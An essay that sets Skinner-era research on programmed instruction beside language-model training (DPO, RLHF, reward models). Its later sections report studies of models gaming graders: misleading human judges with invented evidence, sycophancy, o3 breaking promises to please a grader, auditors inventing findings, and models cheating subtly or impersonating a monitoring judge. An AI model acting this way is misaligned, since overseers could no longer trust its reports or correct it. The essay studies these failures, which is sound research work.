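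Amato's study is one of the clearest cases in which writing answers was not worth the effort. It tested 223 students in a basic public-speaking course on how to outline and organise a speech. Some watched a 45-minute videotaped lecture. Others used a 62-frame programme on the same material, either writing the missing words or reading the complete sentences with those words underlined. Three more groups used combinations of these methods, and a control group took only the 45-question multiple-choice test.

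The writers averaged 36.70 correct answers and the readers 36.53, both far ahead of the lecture group (26.60) and the control group (15.30). But the writers took 40 minutes and the readers 17, so the extra 23 minutes raised the average by less than a fifth of a question. The effect size, which expresses the difference in standard deviations so that results from different tests can be compared, was about 0.05, or practically nothing. Another group wrote the answers first and then read the completed programme. They averaged 37.27 and took nearly an hour.

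Amato did not test the students again later, because they kept using the material in class. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a benefit like the one Krumboltz and Weisman saw after two weeks. The test was also multiple-choice, the kind on which Fry's two groups had looked the same.

### What changed when a computer held back the answer

Unlike a booklet, a computer can stop students from looking ahead. In 1991 Tudor and Bostow used one to give 315 frames about writing automated lessons to five groups of 15 students. One group read complete sentences, and another also saw the answers as feedback. A third group answered in their heads. The last two groups typed their answers, one with correction and one without.

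On a 47-question test that required written answers, average scores ranged from 35 per cent for the plain readers to 49 per cent for the students who typed with correction. The researchers then asked everyone to write two frames of their own to teach someone to use a washing machine. Students who had typed or thought their answers wrote better frames than the readers. Writing frames is a harder test of understanding than filling in words from the lesson, so this result is good evidence that answering helped with more than memorising.

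Wong repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with 40 undergraduates who had never taken psychology. They worked through 90 frames from Holland and Skinner's programme on the principles of reinforcement. A typical frame read: "Both positive and negative reinforcement ---- the rate of response." The answer was "increase".

Each group had eight students and worked in a different way. The first group read complete sentences. The second read sentences with a gap and the missing word below. The third thought of the missing word before seeing it, the fourth said it aloud, and the fifth typed it. Everyone then took a 25-question test on sentences from the programme. In a second test, they had to recognise the principles in written examples of behaviour and supply the right terms.

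| What the students did | Time on the programme | Sentences from the programme | New examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read complete sentences | 25 minutes | 38% | 46% |
| Read sentences with a gap, with the answer in view | 27 minutes | 57% | 52% |
| Thought the answer | 31 minutes | 56% | 68% |
| Said the answer aloud | 30 minutes | 62% | 64% |
| Typed the answer | 49 minutes | 72% | 72% |

Students who typed their answers did much better than those who only read, but typing was not the only difference between the groups. The computer checked each letter as the student typed it and did not move on until the word was complete. The other groups who answered marked their own answers, much as students did on Skinner's disk machine. Typing also took about 20 minutes longer than thinking or speaking. Wong acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of typing from that of the correction.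 The first test also favoured the typists because they had already typed the same words into the same sentences.

The groups were also very small, with eight students in each. One of the students who only read scored 72 per cent on the first test, as much as the average typist. The difference between typing and thinking was more than a standard deviation, but with groups this small it could easily be much smaller or larger in a repeat of the experiment.

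The students in the second row of the table did not have to answer anything, yet on the first test they did as well as those who thought the answers. Perhaps some of them tried to guess the word before looking down. But on new examples they did clearly worse than that group. Wong suggests that they may have learned the key words without reading much of the sentence around them. If so, a test of key words alone would not show the main thing they had missed. On new examples, none of the 16 students in the two reading groups scored above 60 per cent, while 20 of the 24 who had thought, said or typed their answers did.

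### Why reading did so well in 1963 and so badly in 1993

Amato's readers matched the students who composed, and Wong's plain readers fell far behind them. One obvious difference is the final test, in which Amato's students chose their answers and Wong's had to write them. The reading material also differed. Amato underlined the words that other students had to supply, which showed the readers what to pay attention to, while Wong's plain readers saw sentences with no words marked. When Wong marked the important word, by leaving a gap and printing the word underneath, the average rose from 38 to 57 per cent. Part of the apparent benefit of answering may therefore come from knowing which word matters.

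Knapp and Desrochers put the key words in bold for the students who only read, and found a gap of only eight points between reading and choosing. This fits the same explanation, but their test was also multiple-choice, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

Amato had also revised the programme until students in trials made fewer than 6 per cent errors. Skinner would have approved of the low error rate, but filling such easy gaps may not involve much more than reading the words. Amato remarks that obvious frames perhaps should not require a response. Kemp and Holland later traced many of the conflicting results to programmes whose gaps students could fill without reading most of the lesson.

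The newness of the terms probably matters too. In 1969 Tobias taught college students how the heart and blood vessels work, using 143 frames, 89 of them on technical material and the rest on familiar material. Students who wrote their answers did 9.4 per cent better on the technical material than students who only read, but no better on the familiar material. Together with Williams's experiment on animals, this suggests that composing helps most when the student does not yet know the word. Tobias and a colleague later taught Hebrew rituals to 104 pupils from Catholic and Jewish schools, and those who knew least at the start benefited most from composing their answers.

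The rule has at least one clear exception. Entwistle, Huggins and Phelps taught the programming language FORTRAN to 100 engineering undergraduates, who either wrote answers or read. The two groups did equally well, both immediately and on a surprise test two days later, even when the answers were technical terms. Engineering students may pick up such terms easily enough by reading, but this is a guess.

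How much understanding the final task requires may also matter. Avner, Moore and Smith gave 700 chemistry students one of two versions of a computer lesson before laboratory work. One version required answers, and the other required only a keypress to continue. For laboratory decisions that needed a good understanding, 57 per cent of the students who had answered made no errors, compared with 30 per cent of the others. For decisions that mostly meant following instructions, the figures were 69 and 77 per cent, not a significant difference. However, only the students who answered got feedback, so the experiment supports combining answering with feedback but cannot show the effect of answering alone.

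### Generating words and practising recall

Memory researchers have studied a very similar phenomenon outside the classroom, called the generation effect. People tend to remember words better if they have produced them than if they have only read them. In a typical experiment, some people read the pair "hot, cold" while others see "hot, c----" and complete the second word, much as a student would complete one of Skinner's frames. Those who completed the word are more likely to remember "cold" later.

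Everyone in such an experiment already knows the word "cold", though, and is tested on whether they remember that it was on the list. A student learning about the heart may never have seen the word "ventricle" and has to learn both the word and what it refers to. The generation effect makes it plausible that supplying a word helps, but it does not show how much a student will learn from supplying an unfamiliar word, the kind for which Tobias and Williams found the benefit.

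Retrieval practice is the related idea that trying to remember something makes it easier to remember later, so a test can help students learn as well as measure what they know. Pressey had noticed much the same about his machine. In most of Skinner's frames, students supply a word they have just met, while a test typically comes after a longer gap, when remembering takes more effort. The frames closest to retrieval practice are those in which Skinner brought back an old term, such as the temperature at which objects begin to glow, after other material.

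Haynie, in *Effects of Multiple-Choice and Short-Answer Tests on Delayed Retention Learning*, found that a multiple-choice test gave better practice than a test without options, even though the latter demands more recall. 187 technology students received a 34-page booklet about materials developed for space exploration. When they returned it, 63 of them took a multiple-choice test, 64 took a test with the same 20 questions but no options, and 60 took no test. Three weeks later, everyone took an unannounced multiple-choice test of 30 questions, 20 of which covered the same facts as the earlier tests.

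| First test | Questions on facts already tested (out of 20) | Questions on other facts (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 14.05 | 5.00 |
| Short written answers | 12.48 | 4.38 |
| None | 10.33 | 3.52 |

On the facts that both groups had already faced, the multiple-choice group scored about half a standard deviation higher. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other facts, so the multiple-choice group's lead probably was not just a result of studying harder.

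Haynie offers two explanations. Multiple-choice options can remind a student of something half-forgotten, which a blank line cannot do. The multiple-choice group may also have done better because the final test was multiple-choice too. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the first points to a weakness of composing without feedback. A student who cannot think of the answer to an open question learns nothing from it unless someone then supplies the answer. Skinner's machine always supplied it, so Haynie's result is weak evidence against its design.

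The comparison with the untested group is less reliable than it looks, because those students took part in a different year and their teacher had told them there would be no test. They also did worse on facts that had not appeared in any earlier test, which suggests that the other groups had read the booklet more carefully. Haynie had found in an earlier experiment that announcing a test without giving one did not improve retention, but the scores on the new questions are a reason to doubt that taking a test fully explains the difference here.

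Little and Bjork's experiments also suggest that multiple-choice questions can be good practice if the wrong options are plausible. But Haynie cites earlier research suggesting that many teachers do not write such questions well, which is a practical point in favour of having students write their own answers.

### When the extra time is worth it

Composing almost always took longer than the alternative, and sometimes more than twice as long. What students got for that time varied enormously.

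| Experiment | Time for those who answered openly | Time for the others | What the extra time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amato | 40 minutes, writing | 17 minutes, reading | Less than a fifth of a question out of 45 |
| Cummings and Goldstein | 99 minutes, writing | 50 minutes, thinking | Higher scores, immediately and ten days later |
| Wittrock | 165 minutes, speaking | 120 minutes, listening | A benefit that depended on the child's mental age |
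| Krumboltz and Weisman | About 10 per cent longer, writing | Thinking or reading | Nothing at first, higher scores after two weeks |
| Wong | 49 minutes, typing | 25 minutes, reading | About 8 more questions out of 25 |

In Wong's experiment, answering silently or aloud took five or six minutes longer than only reading and raised scores on new examples by about 20 percentage points. Typing the answer took almost another 20 minutes and added only four to eight points. If those figures held up with more students, a teacher with limited time would do better to have students answer silently or aloud, though only typing gives the teacher a record of whether they answered.

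Most of these comparisons are unfair to the faster group because its members did not get to study for the time they saved. Amato's readers could have gone through the whole programme twice and still finished before the writers. If rereading had taught them at least as much as writing, writing would have been a poor use of time, even in experiments where the writers did better.

In *Degree of Constructed-Response Interaction in Computer-Based Programmed-Instruction*, Kritch and Bostow (1998) taught 155 undergraduates to use a computer language for writing lessons. One group had to supply key parts of the material frequently, another did so half as often, and a third group only tapped a key to continue. Each student in a fourth group spent the same time with the material as a paired student in the first. The students who answered most often did best, both on the test and when they had to apply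 what they had learned, and those who only tapped a key did worst. The fourth group's results showed that extra time alone could not explain the advantage.

Composing answers seems to teach students something that extra time does not, at least when they are learning technical material that they will have to use. The measured benefit was moderate: about 9 per cent for technical terms in Tobias's experiment, and 14 percentage points between students who only read and the best typing group in Tudor and Bostow's, though correction may have contributed to that difference. When the material was familiar or the final test supplied the options, researchers often found no benefit from writing the answers, even where it took students twice as long.

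## Who composes and who recognises when a language model is trained

On Skinner's disk machine, the student composed an answer and then judged it against the printed one. In reinforcement learning, different programs do these two jobs. The language model always composes the answer, and a reward model or an automatic check does the recognising.

Language models in reinforcement learning compose their answers, as Skinner demanded of learners. It is an open question what they will learn from a judge that recognises answers that look good. The other phases of training divide composing and recognising differently.

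### Filling in the next word

Next-word prediction closely resembles one of Skinner's frames. The model fills the blank after "The higher the temperature of the filament the", and the feedback always includes the right answer, just as Skinner's machine showed the answer when the student lifted the lever.

A student gives one word, but the model assigns probabilities to many. It might assign 40 per cent to "brighter" and 10 per cent to "whiter", and the update changes both figures at once. The next blank follows the original text, whatever the model predicted, so during this phase the model never continues from its own mistake. Nobody judges whether "whiter" would have been acceptable, because the text is the answer key, as rigid as the sliders on Skinner's machine for young children. The same is true of instruction fine-tuning.

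### Learning from pairs of finished answers

The phase closest to multiple choice is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF. Each training example is a pair of finished answers to the same question, labelled to show which one people preferred. The model writes nothing in this phase; the training program computes how probable the model makes each answer and adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the other's. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a classification problem.

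For each pair, training tries to increase this quantity:

log(new probability of better answer ÷ old probability) − log(new probability of worse answer ÷ old probability)

Suppose both answers start with a probability of 10 per cent (in practice, long answers start far lower). If the better answer rises to 16 per cent and the worse one falls to 2 per cent, their ratios of new to old probability are 1.6 and 0.2, so the first is eight times the second. If the better answer falls to 8 per cent and the worse one to 1 per cent, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.1, and the first is again eight times the second. DPO's loss is the same in both cases, although in the second case 11 percentage points have moved to answers outside the pair, which may be worse than either.

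A known side effect of DPO is that good answers can become less likely during training that should favour them. This happens easily when the good and bad answers share much of their wording, because making one less probable tends to make the other less probable too. Skinner worried that wrong options would strengthen wrong behaviour, whereas DPO weakens the wrong option but sometimes weakens the right one as well.

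In theory, a model should gain nothing by writing its own answers instead. The reward model that scores them has learned from the same labelled pairs, so the new answers add no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, RLHF and DPO produce the same final model.

Their experiments with summaries of online posts gave a different result. One model was trained by DPO on the human-labelled pairs. Another, starting from the same point, wrote 25 summaries of each post. A reward model ranked these, and the language model was then trained by DPO on its own best and worst summaries. Both models took the same number of training steps, but the one trained on its own summaries did better when GPT-4o judged the results. A round of this training, which needed no new human labels, also improved a model that had already gone through ordinary DPO.

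Nearly tripling the number of practice examples barely helped, so the quantity of data does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, training can learn a fairly simple judge from the labelled pairs and then search only for writing that this judge scores highly. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the writer picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the writer. The researchers found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals, but they tested it on only one kind of task.

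On this explanation, the model that composed learned more than the one that only compared because the judge is simple, and composing is just a convenient way to use that simplicity. The result therefore may not support Skinner as much as it appears to. The same gap between judging and writing makes RLHF possible, because people can often recognise a good explanation that they could not have written. However, someone who could not have written the explanation may also miss what is wrong with it.

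### From preferences to a score

A reward model is often a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a whole answer. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the chance that people will prefer A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 52 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives it about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded judgements as well as possible.

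The formula assumes that a single scale describes everyone's preferences. Swamy and colleagues concede that this is unreasonable when the judgements come from many different people. If half of them strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the model will score both kinds about equally, which matches nobody's preferences. The formula also discards the reasons for a preference. A person may prefer an answer because it deals with an awkward special case, but preference training compresses that judgement into one number, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out.

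With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the mathematically best outcome of RLHF has a simple form:

new share of an answer ∝ old share × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100 per cent. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model drift further.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a question, β is 0.2, and the judge favours clear writing.

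| Kind of answer | Share before | Score | exp(r / β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 30% | 1.0 | 148 | 67% |
| Convincing but wrong | 20% | 0.9 | 90 | 27% |
| Clumsy but correct | 50% | 0.4 | 7 | 6% |

The average score rises from 0.68 to 0.94 while the share of correct answers falls from 80 to 73 per cent, so anyone watching only the reward would think training had gone very well.

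The judge in this example gives its highest score to a correct answer, so it is not especially bad, but it scores the clumsy correct answer far below the convincing wrong one. Most of the probability that the clumsy answers lose goes to clear correct ones, but some goes to convincing wrong ones.

A weaker penalty would help here. Correct answers return to 80 per cent with β at 0.1 and reach 92 per cent with β at 0.05, because the model almost always gives the answer with the highest score. But if the top two scores change places, correct answers fall to 51 per cent with β at 0.2 and to 17 per cent with β at 0.05. By the preference formula, a score gap of 0.1 means that people prefer one answer to the other only about 52 times in 100, yet with a weak penalty even this slight preference can determine nearly everything the model writes.

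### Wrong answers that people accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this effect in people. The researchers trained two small models, one on reading questions and one on programming problems. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a general reward model, based on users' preferences between chatbot answers, and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments. For programming, the reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people checking programs tended to write a few simple tests.

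The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students to decide whether answers were correct, giving them three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people judged the models' answers correct more often after it.

| Task and judge used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
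|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The columns on wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare the same questions. After training, the reading models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more persuasive invented evidence, including statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, yet often passed every test the students wrote.

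The reading experiment, however, had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. It received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could score how plausible the argument sounded but could not check it. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the code cut them so short for the language model that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

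According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's first author replied that the judges in an earlier human study had not seen the whole story either. The critics point out that those judges had other help working out which argument was right.

They then reran the reading task with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and showed the whole story to both it and the judge. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they removed the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing story therefore explains why the model learned so little, but something about the older set-up must also have contributed to the original result.

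The critics did not repeat the human part of the study or rerun the programming task, where they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problems. People did accept more wrong answers after the original training. But in the reading task, the model could rarely work out the right answer and the judge could not recognise it, so training could improve little except how persuasively the model argued. The result is better evidence about judges who lack the necessary information than about RLHF in general.

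### Flattery

Sycophancy, or flattery, means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken suggestion. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved of flawed answers because they were assertive, long or flattering. A reward model trained on such judgements can learn the same preferences.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has led released products to mislead people, but say the feedback in those cases came from users, not paid annotators. The distinction seems important because an annotator usually rates an answer to someone else's question, while a user who gives a thumbs-up may be approving an answer that has just flattered them.

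Flattery can spread even when the reward depends only on being right. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) explain this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how the average level of a trait changes between generations. In training, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between whether an answer has the trait and how much more probable the answer becomes. A trait that tends to occur in rewarded answers will therefore spread, whether or not it helped to earn the reward.

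In the worked example, training multiplied the share of convincing wrong answers by about 1.36, raising it from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent. The average multiplier across all answers, weighted by their starting shares, is always 1. The convincing wrong answers gained because they were well written and the judge scored good writing highly, not because they were wrong.

The researchers tested the equation on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. One question was to calculate (36 + 22) × 6, with a note that another person had suggested option D, which was correct. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right, but the researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10 to 90 per cent. When most suggestions are correct, agreeing with them usually earns the reward, so a tendency to agree can spread along with correct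 arithmetic.

To measure that tendency, they used 512 questions with wrong suggestions and counted how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when that answer was suggested. The equation's predictions closely matched the measured changes during training. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an accurate judge is not enough to prevent flattery, and that the training questions also need to include enough cases in which agreeing is wrong.

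The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses similar mathematics to predict how far a behaviour will spread during reinforcement learning, based on how common it was beforehand and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. In 318 training runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains in reward was 0.79. The developers then used such predictions to choose filters and reward changes that would suppress unwanted habits, such as heavy reliance on templates or needless formatting.

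### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn about the judge itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model followed the grader's preference instead of the user's request. The researchers call behaviour reward-seeking when it depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

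Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that notices it could cheat on a software test but decides against it because a grader would probably catch the cheating. That model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, and in this case it behaves as its developers want.

Such good behaviour makes reward-seeking hard to measure, because a model that seeks the grader's approval will often write the same answer as one that aims to do the task. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two copies of a model different beliefs about the grader by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers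 put the claims in training documents rather than in a prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, a model could not finish the task without breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, if documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, if documents said the grader rewards honesty |
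|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, even though the documents said the company's leadership wanted the opposite. The 87 per cent is close to how often this version broke the promise before it trained on any documents. The larger change therefore came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model much more honest, but apparently for the wrong reason.

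The results were similar for harmless choices of programming style. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences as training went on, for instance in choosing between single and double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between users and the company's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the balance between the two sides changed comparatively little. The researchers had also checked their method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership, and each time it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please.

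Changing the documents shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. Training that rewarded the model for cheating on tests increased the shift to 86 points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, though not that it always does. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the tests covered a narrow range of mostly coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The two models and their training differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why the results differed.

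*Physics of RL* offers one possible reason why reward-seeking spreads in some training runs and not in others. A trick for passing one kind of test helps only on that kind, whereas working out what the grader checks can earn reward almost anywhere. In the essay's simplified mathematical model, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, and enough variety can make it dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

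Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. It likewise predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. This is a problem for developers, who also want varied training to make models more widely useful. Højmark and colleagues add that variety may not remove reward-seeking once it has developed. If the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each new situation, it gets full reward, so training has nothing to correct.

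### Better judges

The obvious remedy for some of these failures is to give the judge what it needs to recognise a right answer, such as the story in the reading experiment. In other cases the judge has the facts, but the way it scores answers is easy to exploit.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how alarming its findings were or by a yes-or-no reward on targets in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

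The researchers then had an AI judge compare two investigations of the same target, which was harder to exploit. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, so that the auditor would not report a problem in every model. After this training, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. Comparison probably helps because the judge can check an invented finding against a competing account of the same target.

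A judge can also reason before it gives a score, for example by solving the problem itself. It then composes an answer before recognising one, like a teacher who works through a sum before marking it. This should help against answers that merely look right, but only if the judge can solve the problem. Tayal and colleagues report that models reason better with criticism from a separately trained critic than with their own, and that self-correction suffers when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. Reasoning also cannot supply missing facts. The reward model in the original reading experiment was never given the story, so even careful reasoning could not have established what happened in it.

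Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that if a monitor penalises every cheat it detects, training reinforces the cheats it misses. They cite cases in which models learned to cheat too subtly for an AI judge to detect, or fooled the judge by impersonating it.

Their alternative is to let the model learn from the detected cheats, but only in a separate set of weights that they remove after training. In their experiments, this also removed some kinds of cheating that the monitor had not detected, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

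Learned judges have also produced improvements. An early and famous example is InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. But people's preferences were also the source of the reward, so this result alone does not show whether the answers were better or people merely liked them more. Lambert describes preference training as mostly a matter of style, with a smaller gain in ability. Style still matters, because a correct answer is not much use if the reader cannot follow it.

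The effects of rewarding good conduct can also carry over to new situations. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness improved models on several tests of behaviour that the training had not covered. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, found the same with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

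The corrected reading experiment is the most encouraging evidence on correctness. Its judge had been trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, not specifically to recognise right answers about stories. Yet when the judge was given the story, training against its scores raised accuracy by 23 percentage points.

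## When a right answer does not require the lesson

A student can compose a right answer without learning what the frame was meant to teach. In Skinner's physics programme, one frame begins "A neon tube emits light but remains cool" and continues "It is, therefore, not an incandescent ---- of light". The previous frame used the phrase "incandescent source of", so a student can fill the blank with "source" just by completing a familiar phrase. The lesson is that incandescent things give off light because they are hot, so a cool neon tube is not incandescent. A student who skipped the first sentence and overlooked the "not" would still write "source", and the answer would match the key.

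Skinner compared his machine to a good tutor, which "insists that a given point be thoroughly understood" before the student moves on. In the neon tube example, the machine requires only a word. Skinner's collaborator James Holland was more careful in his 1960 paper on teaching machines, where he wrote that an author can safely assume students have learned only the parts of a frame they needed to fill the blank. They may have read and remembered the rest, but the programme does not require them to.

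The rule follows from Skinner's own theory. If finishing a phrase is enough to produce the right word, the reward strengthens finishing phrases.

### Peeking and leaking

For Holland, one reason to use a machine was that it can stop students from getting the right answer without the lesson, for example by peeking at the printed answer and copying it. The disk machine prevented this kind of copying.

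Students can also find an answer in another frame. Skinner noted that when a programme moves in small enough steps, neighbouring frames are often so similar that "one frame reveals the response to another". The frame before the one about the neon tube asks students to complete "an incandescent source of ----", and the frame after it asks what kind of light source a candle flame is. If all three were visible on a page, students could take "light" for the first frame from the neon frame, "source" for the neon frame from the first, and "incandescent" for the candle frame from either. Skinner therefore rejected workbooks and self-scoring test forms, and argued that only a mechanical device could keep the frames independent.

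Publishers printed programmes as books anyway, usually with nothing to stop a student from looking ahead. Raymond Kulhavy observed that students often read the answer first, which is one reason Wong gives for not using printed programmes in experiments. In the early 1970s, Anderson, Kulhavy and Andre found that students learned more when they could see the correct answer only after responding than when they could look at it whenever they liked.

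Computers made peeking harder but did not remove every shortcut. In Wong's experiment, students in the "thinking" group pressed the space bar to reveal the missing word, and the computer could not detect whether they had thought of an answer first. If students who typed kept pressing wrong keys, the program eventually showed them the right letter but recorded the frame as incorrect, so a student could get through by hitting keys at random but would not get a good score.

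Blocking every other route may also have a drawback. In a 1985 experiment that Wong describes, Lundgren taught English grammar with the same frames on paper and on a computer. On a 78-question test, the paper group averaged 62.1 correct answers and the computer group 58.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper group could go back to earlier frames, which the computer did not allow, and Wong suspects this affected the result. A machine that shows one frame at a time prevents peeking, but it also prevents ordinary studying, such as turning back to check what "filament" means.

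### The blackout ratio

A teaching machine can hide the answer and the neighbouring frames, but it can't remove a shortcut within the frame. Skinner revised his programmes by looking for frames that many students got wrong, which would miss a frame that everyone gets right by finishing a familiar phrase.

Correcting a flawed frame can even create a shortcut. Another physics frame tells students that a hot, brightly glowing wire gives off "heat and ----". Skinner explained that he included "heat and" because "heat" would otherwise have been a correct answer, and he wanted "light". But "heat and" is so commonly followed by "light" that a student could probably fill in the blank without reading about the wire.

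In the mid-1960s, Holland and F. D. Kemp developed a measure of this weakness called the blackout ratio. It is the share of a programme's text that one can cover without raising the error rate. To find it, a researcher first records how many errors students make on the complete frames. The researcher then covers words that seem unnecessary for filling the blanks and tries the altered frames on students. If they make no more errors than before, the researcher covers more words and tests again. Once errors rise, the last words covered must have been needed, so the researcher uncovers them and calculates:

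blackout ratio = words covered without raising errors ÷ all words in the programme

If a programme has 1,000 words and students do equally well with 600 of them covered, the ratio is 60 per cent. By Holland's rule, the programme's author can safely assume that students have learned from only the remaining 400.

The neon frame has 16 printed words, not counting the blank. The table compares Skinner's version with one that leaves out "cool" and prints "source". The figures are only an illustration, based on a guess about which words students would need, not a trial.

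| Word left out | Text that would probably be enough | Words covered |
|---|---|---|
| "source" (Skinner's choice) | "incandescent ---- of light" | 13 of 16, or 81% |
| "cool" | "A tube emits light but remains ----. It is, therefore, not an incandescent" | 4 of 16, or 25% |

Both versions contain the same sentences once the student has filled the blank. In Skinner's version, students can ignore the neon tube, its temperature and the word "not", but in the other they have to work out what being cool has to do with not being incandescent.

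Some students, however, might write "cool" after reading only "emits light but remains", because the "but" suggests a contrast and most bright things are hot. They would not need the second sentence, and the ratio would rise to over 60 per cent. An author who already knows the lesson cannot easily predict this, so the procedure relies on testing students. If only 20 students try a frame, one extra mistake raises its error rate by five percentage points, so it is hard to tell exactly when errors begin to rise.

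### What the ratio leaves out

An author can lower the blackout ratio by deleting text that students don't need to answer correctly, without teaching them anything more. This saves students some reading, but it makes the programme worse if the deleted text contained the lesson. The ratio measures only how much of the text students need for their answers, so it can't show whether they need the important part.

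In the spelling lesson on "manufacture", for instance, Skinner told pupils that part of the word comes from an old word for "hand", and that people used to make many things by hand. Pupils can copy out "manu" without knowing this. These sentences would count against the programme in a blackout test, but the lesson is about spelling, so a child who ignores them loses little.

Easy frames early in a programme can also be deliberate. One physics frame gets students to use the word "energy" by having them complete the statement that an object giving off light converts one form of energy into another. Skinner pointed out that the words "form of" readily bring out the answer, because "form of energy" appears earlier in the frame. Three frames later, a sentence about a burning candle checks whether students can supply "energy" without the hint. A single ratio for the whole programme does not distinguish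 a hint that is soon removed from one that remains to the end.

Later frames have another problem, because students who have already learned the material may need less of the text. In the last frame of Skinner's published physics sample, for example, students have to recall 800 degrees. No other temperature appears in the sample, so "---- degrees Celsius" would probably prompt the answer. A student could recall the number and still not know what happens at that temperature.

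### Where students looked

Skinner argued that the immediate feedback in his programmes "encourages a more careful reading of programmed material", whereas a student who skims a textbook may not suffer for it until the examination.

Doran and Holland (1971), in *Eye Movements as a Function of Response Contingencies Measured by Blackout Technique*, found that this depends on which words are left blank. They prepared two versions of one programme that differed only in their blanks. In the version with a low blackout ratio, students needed more of each frame to find the answers than in the other. Eighteen undergraduates worked through half the material in each version while a camera recorded where their eyes rested and for how long. The researchers balanced the order of the versions, so practice or tiredness should not have favoured either.

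Students' eyes rested on fewer places and for less time when they used the version with the high blackout ratio, and they spent less time scanning the frames. Doran and Holland concluded that this material "failed to evoke the students' attention". This is good evidence for the first half of Holland's argument, that students read less thoroughly when the answer does not require it. Because every student used both versions, neither careless readers in one group nor a difference in subject matter can explain the result.

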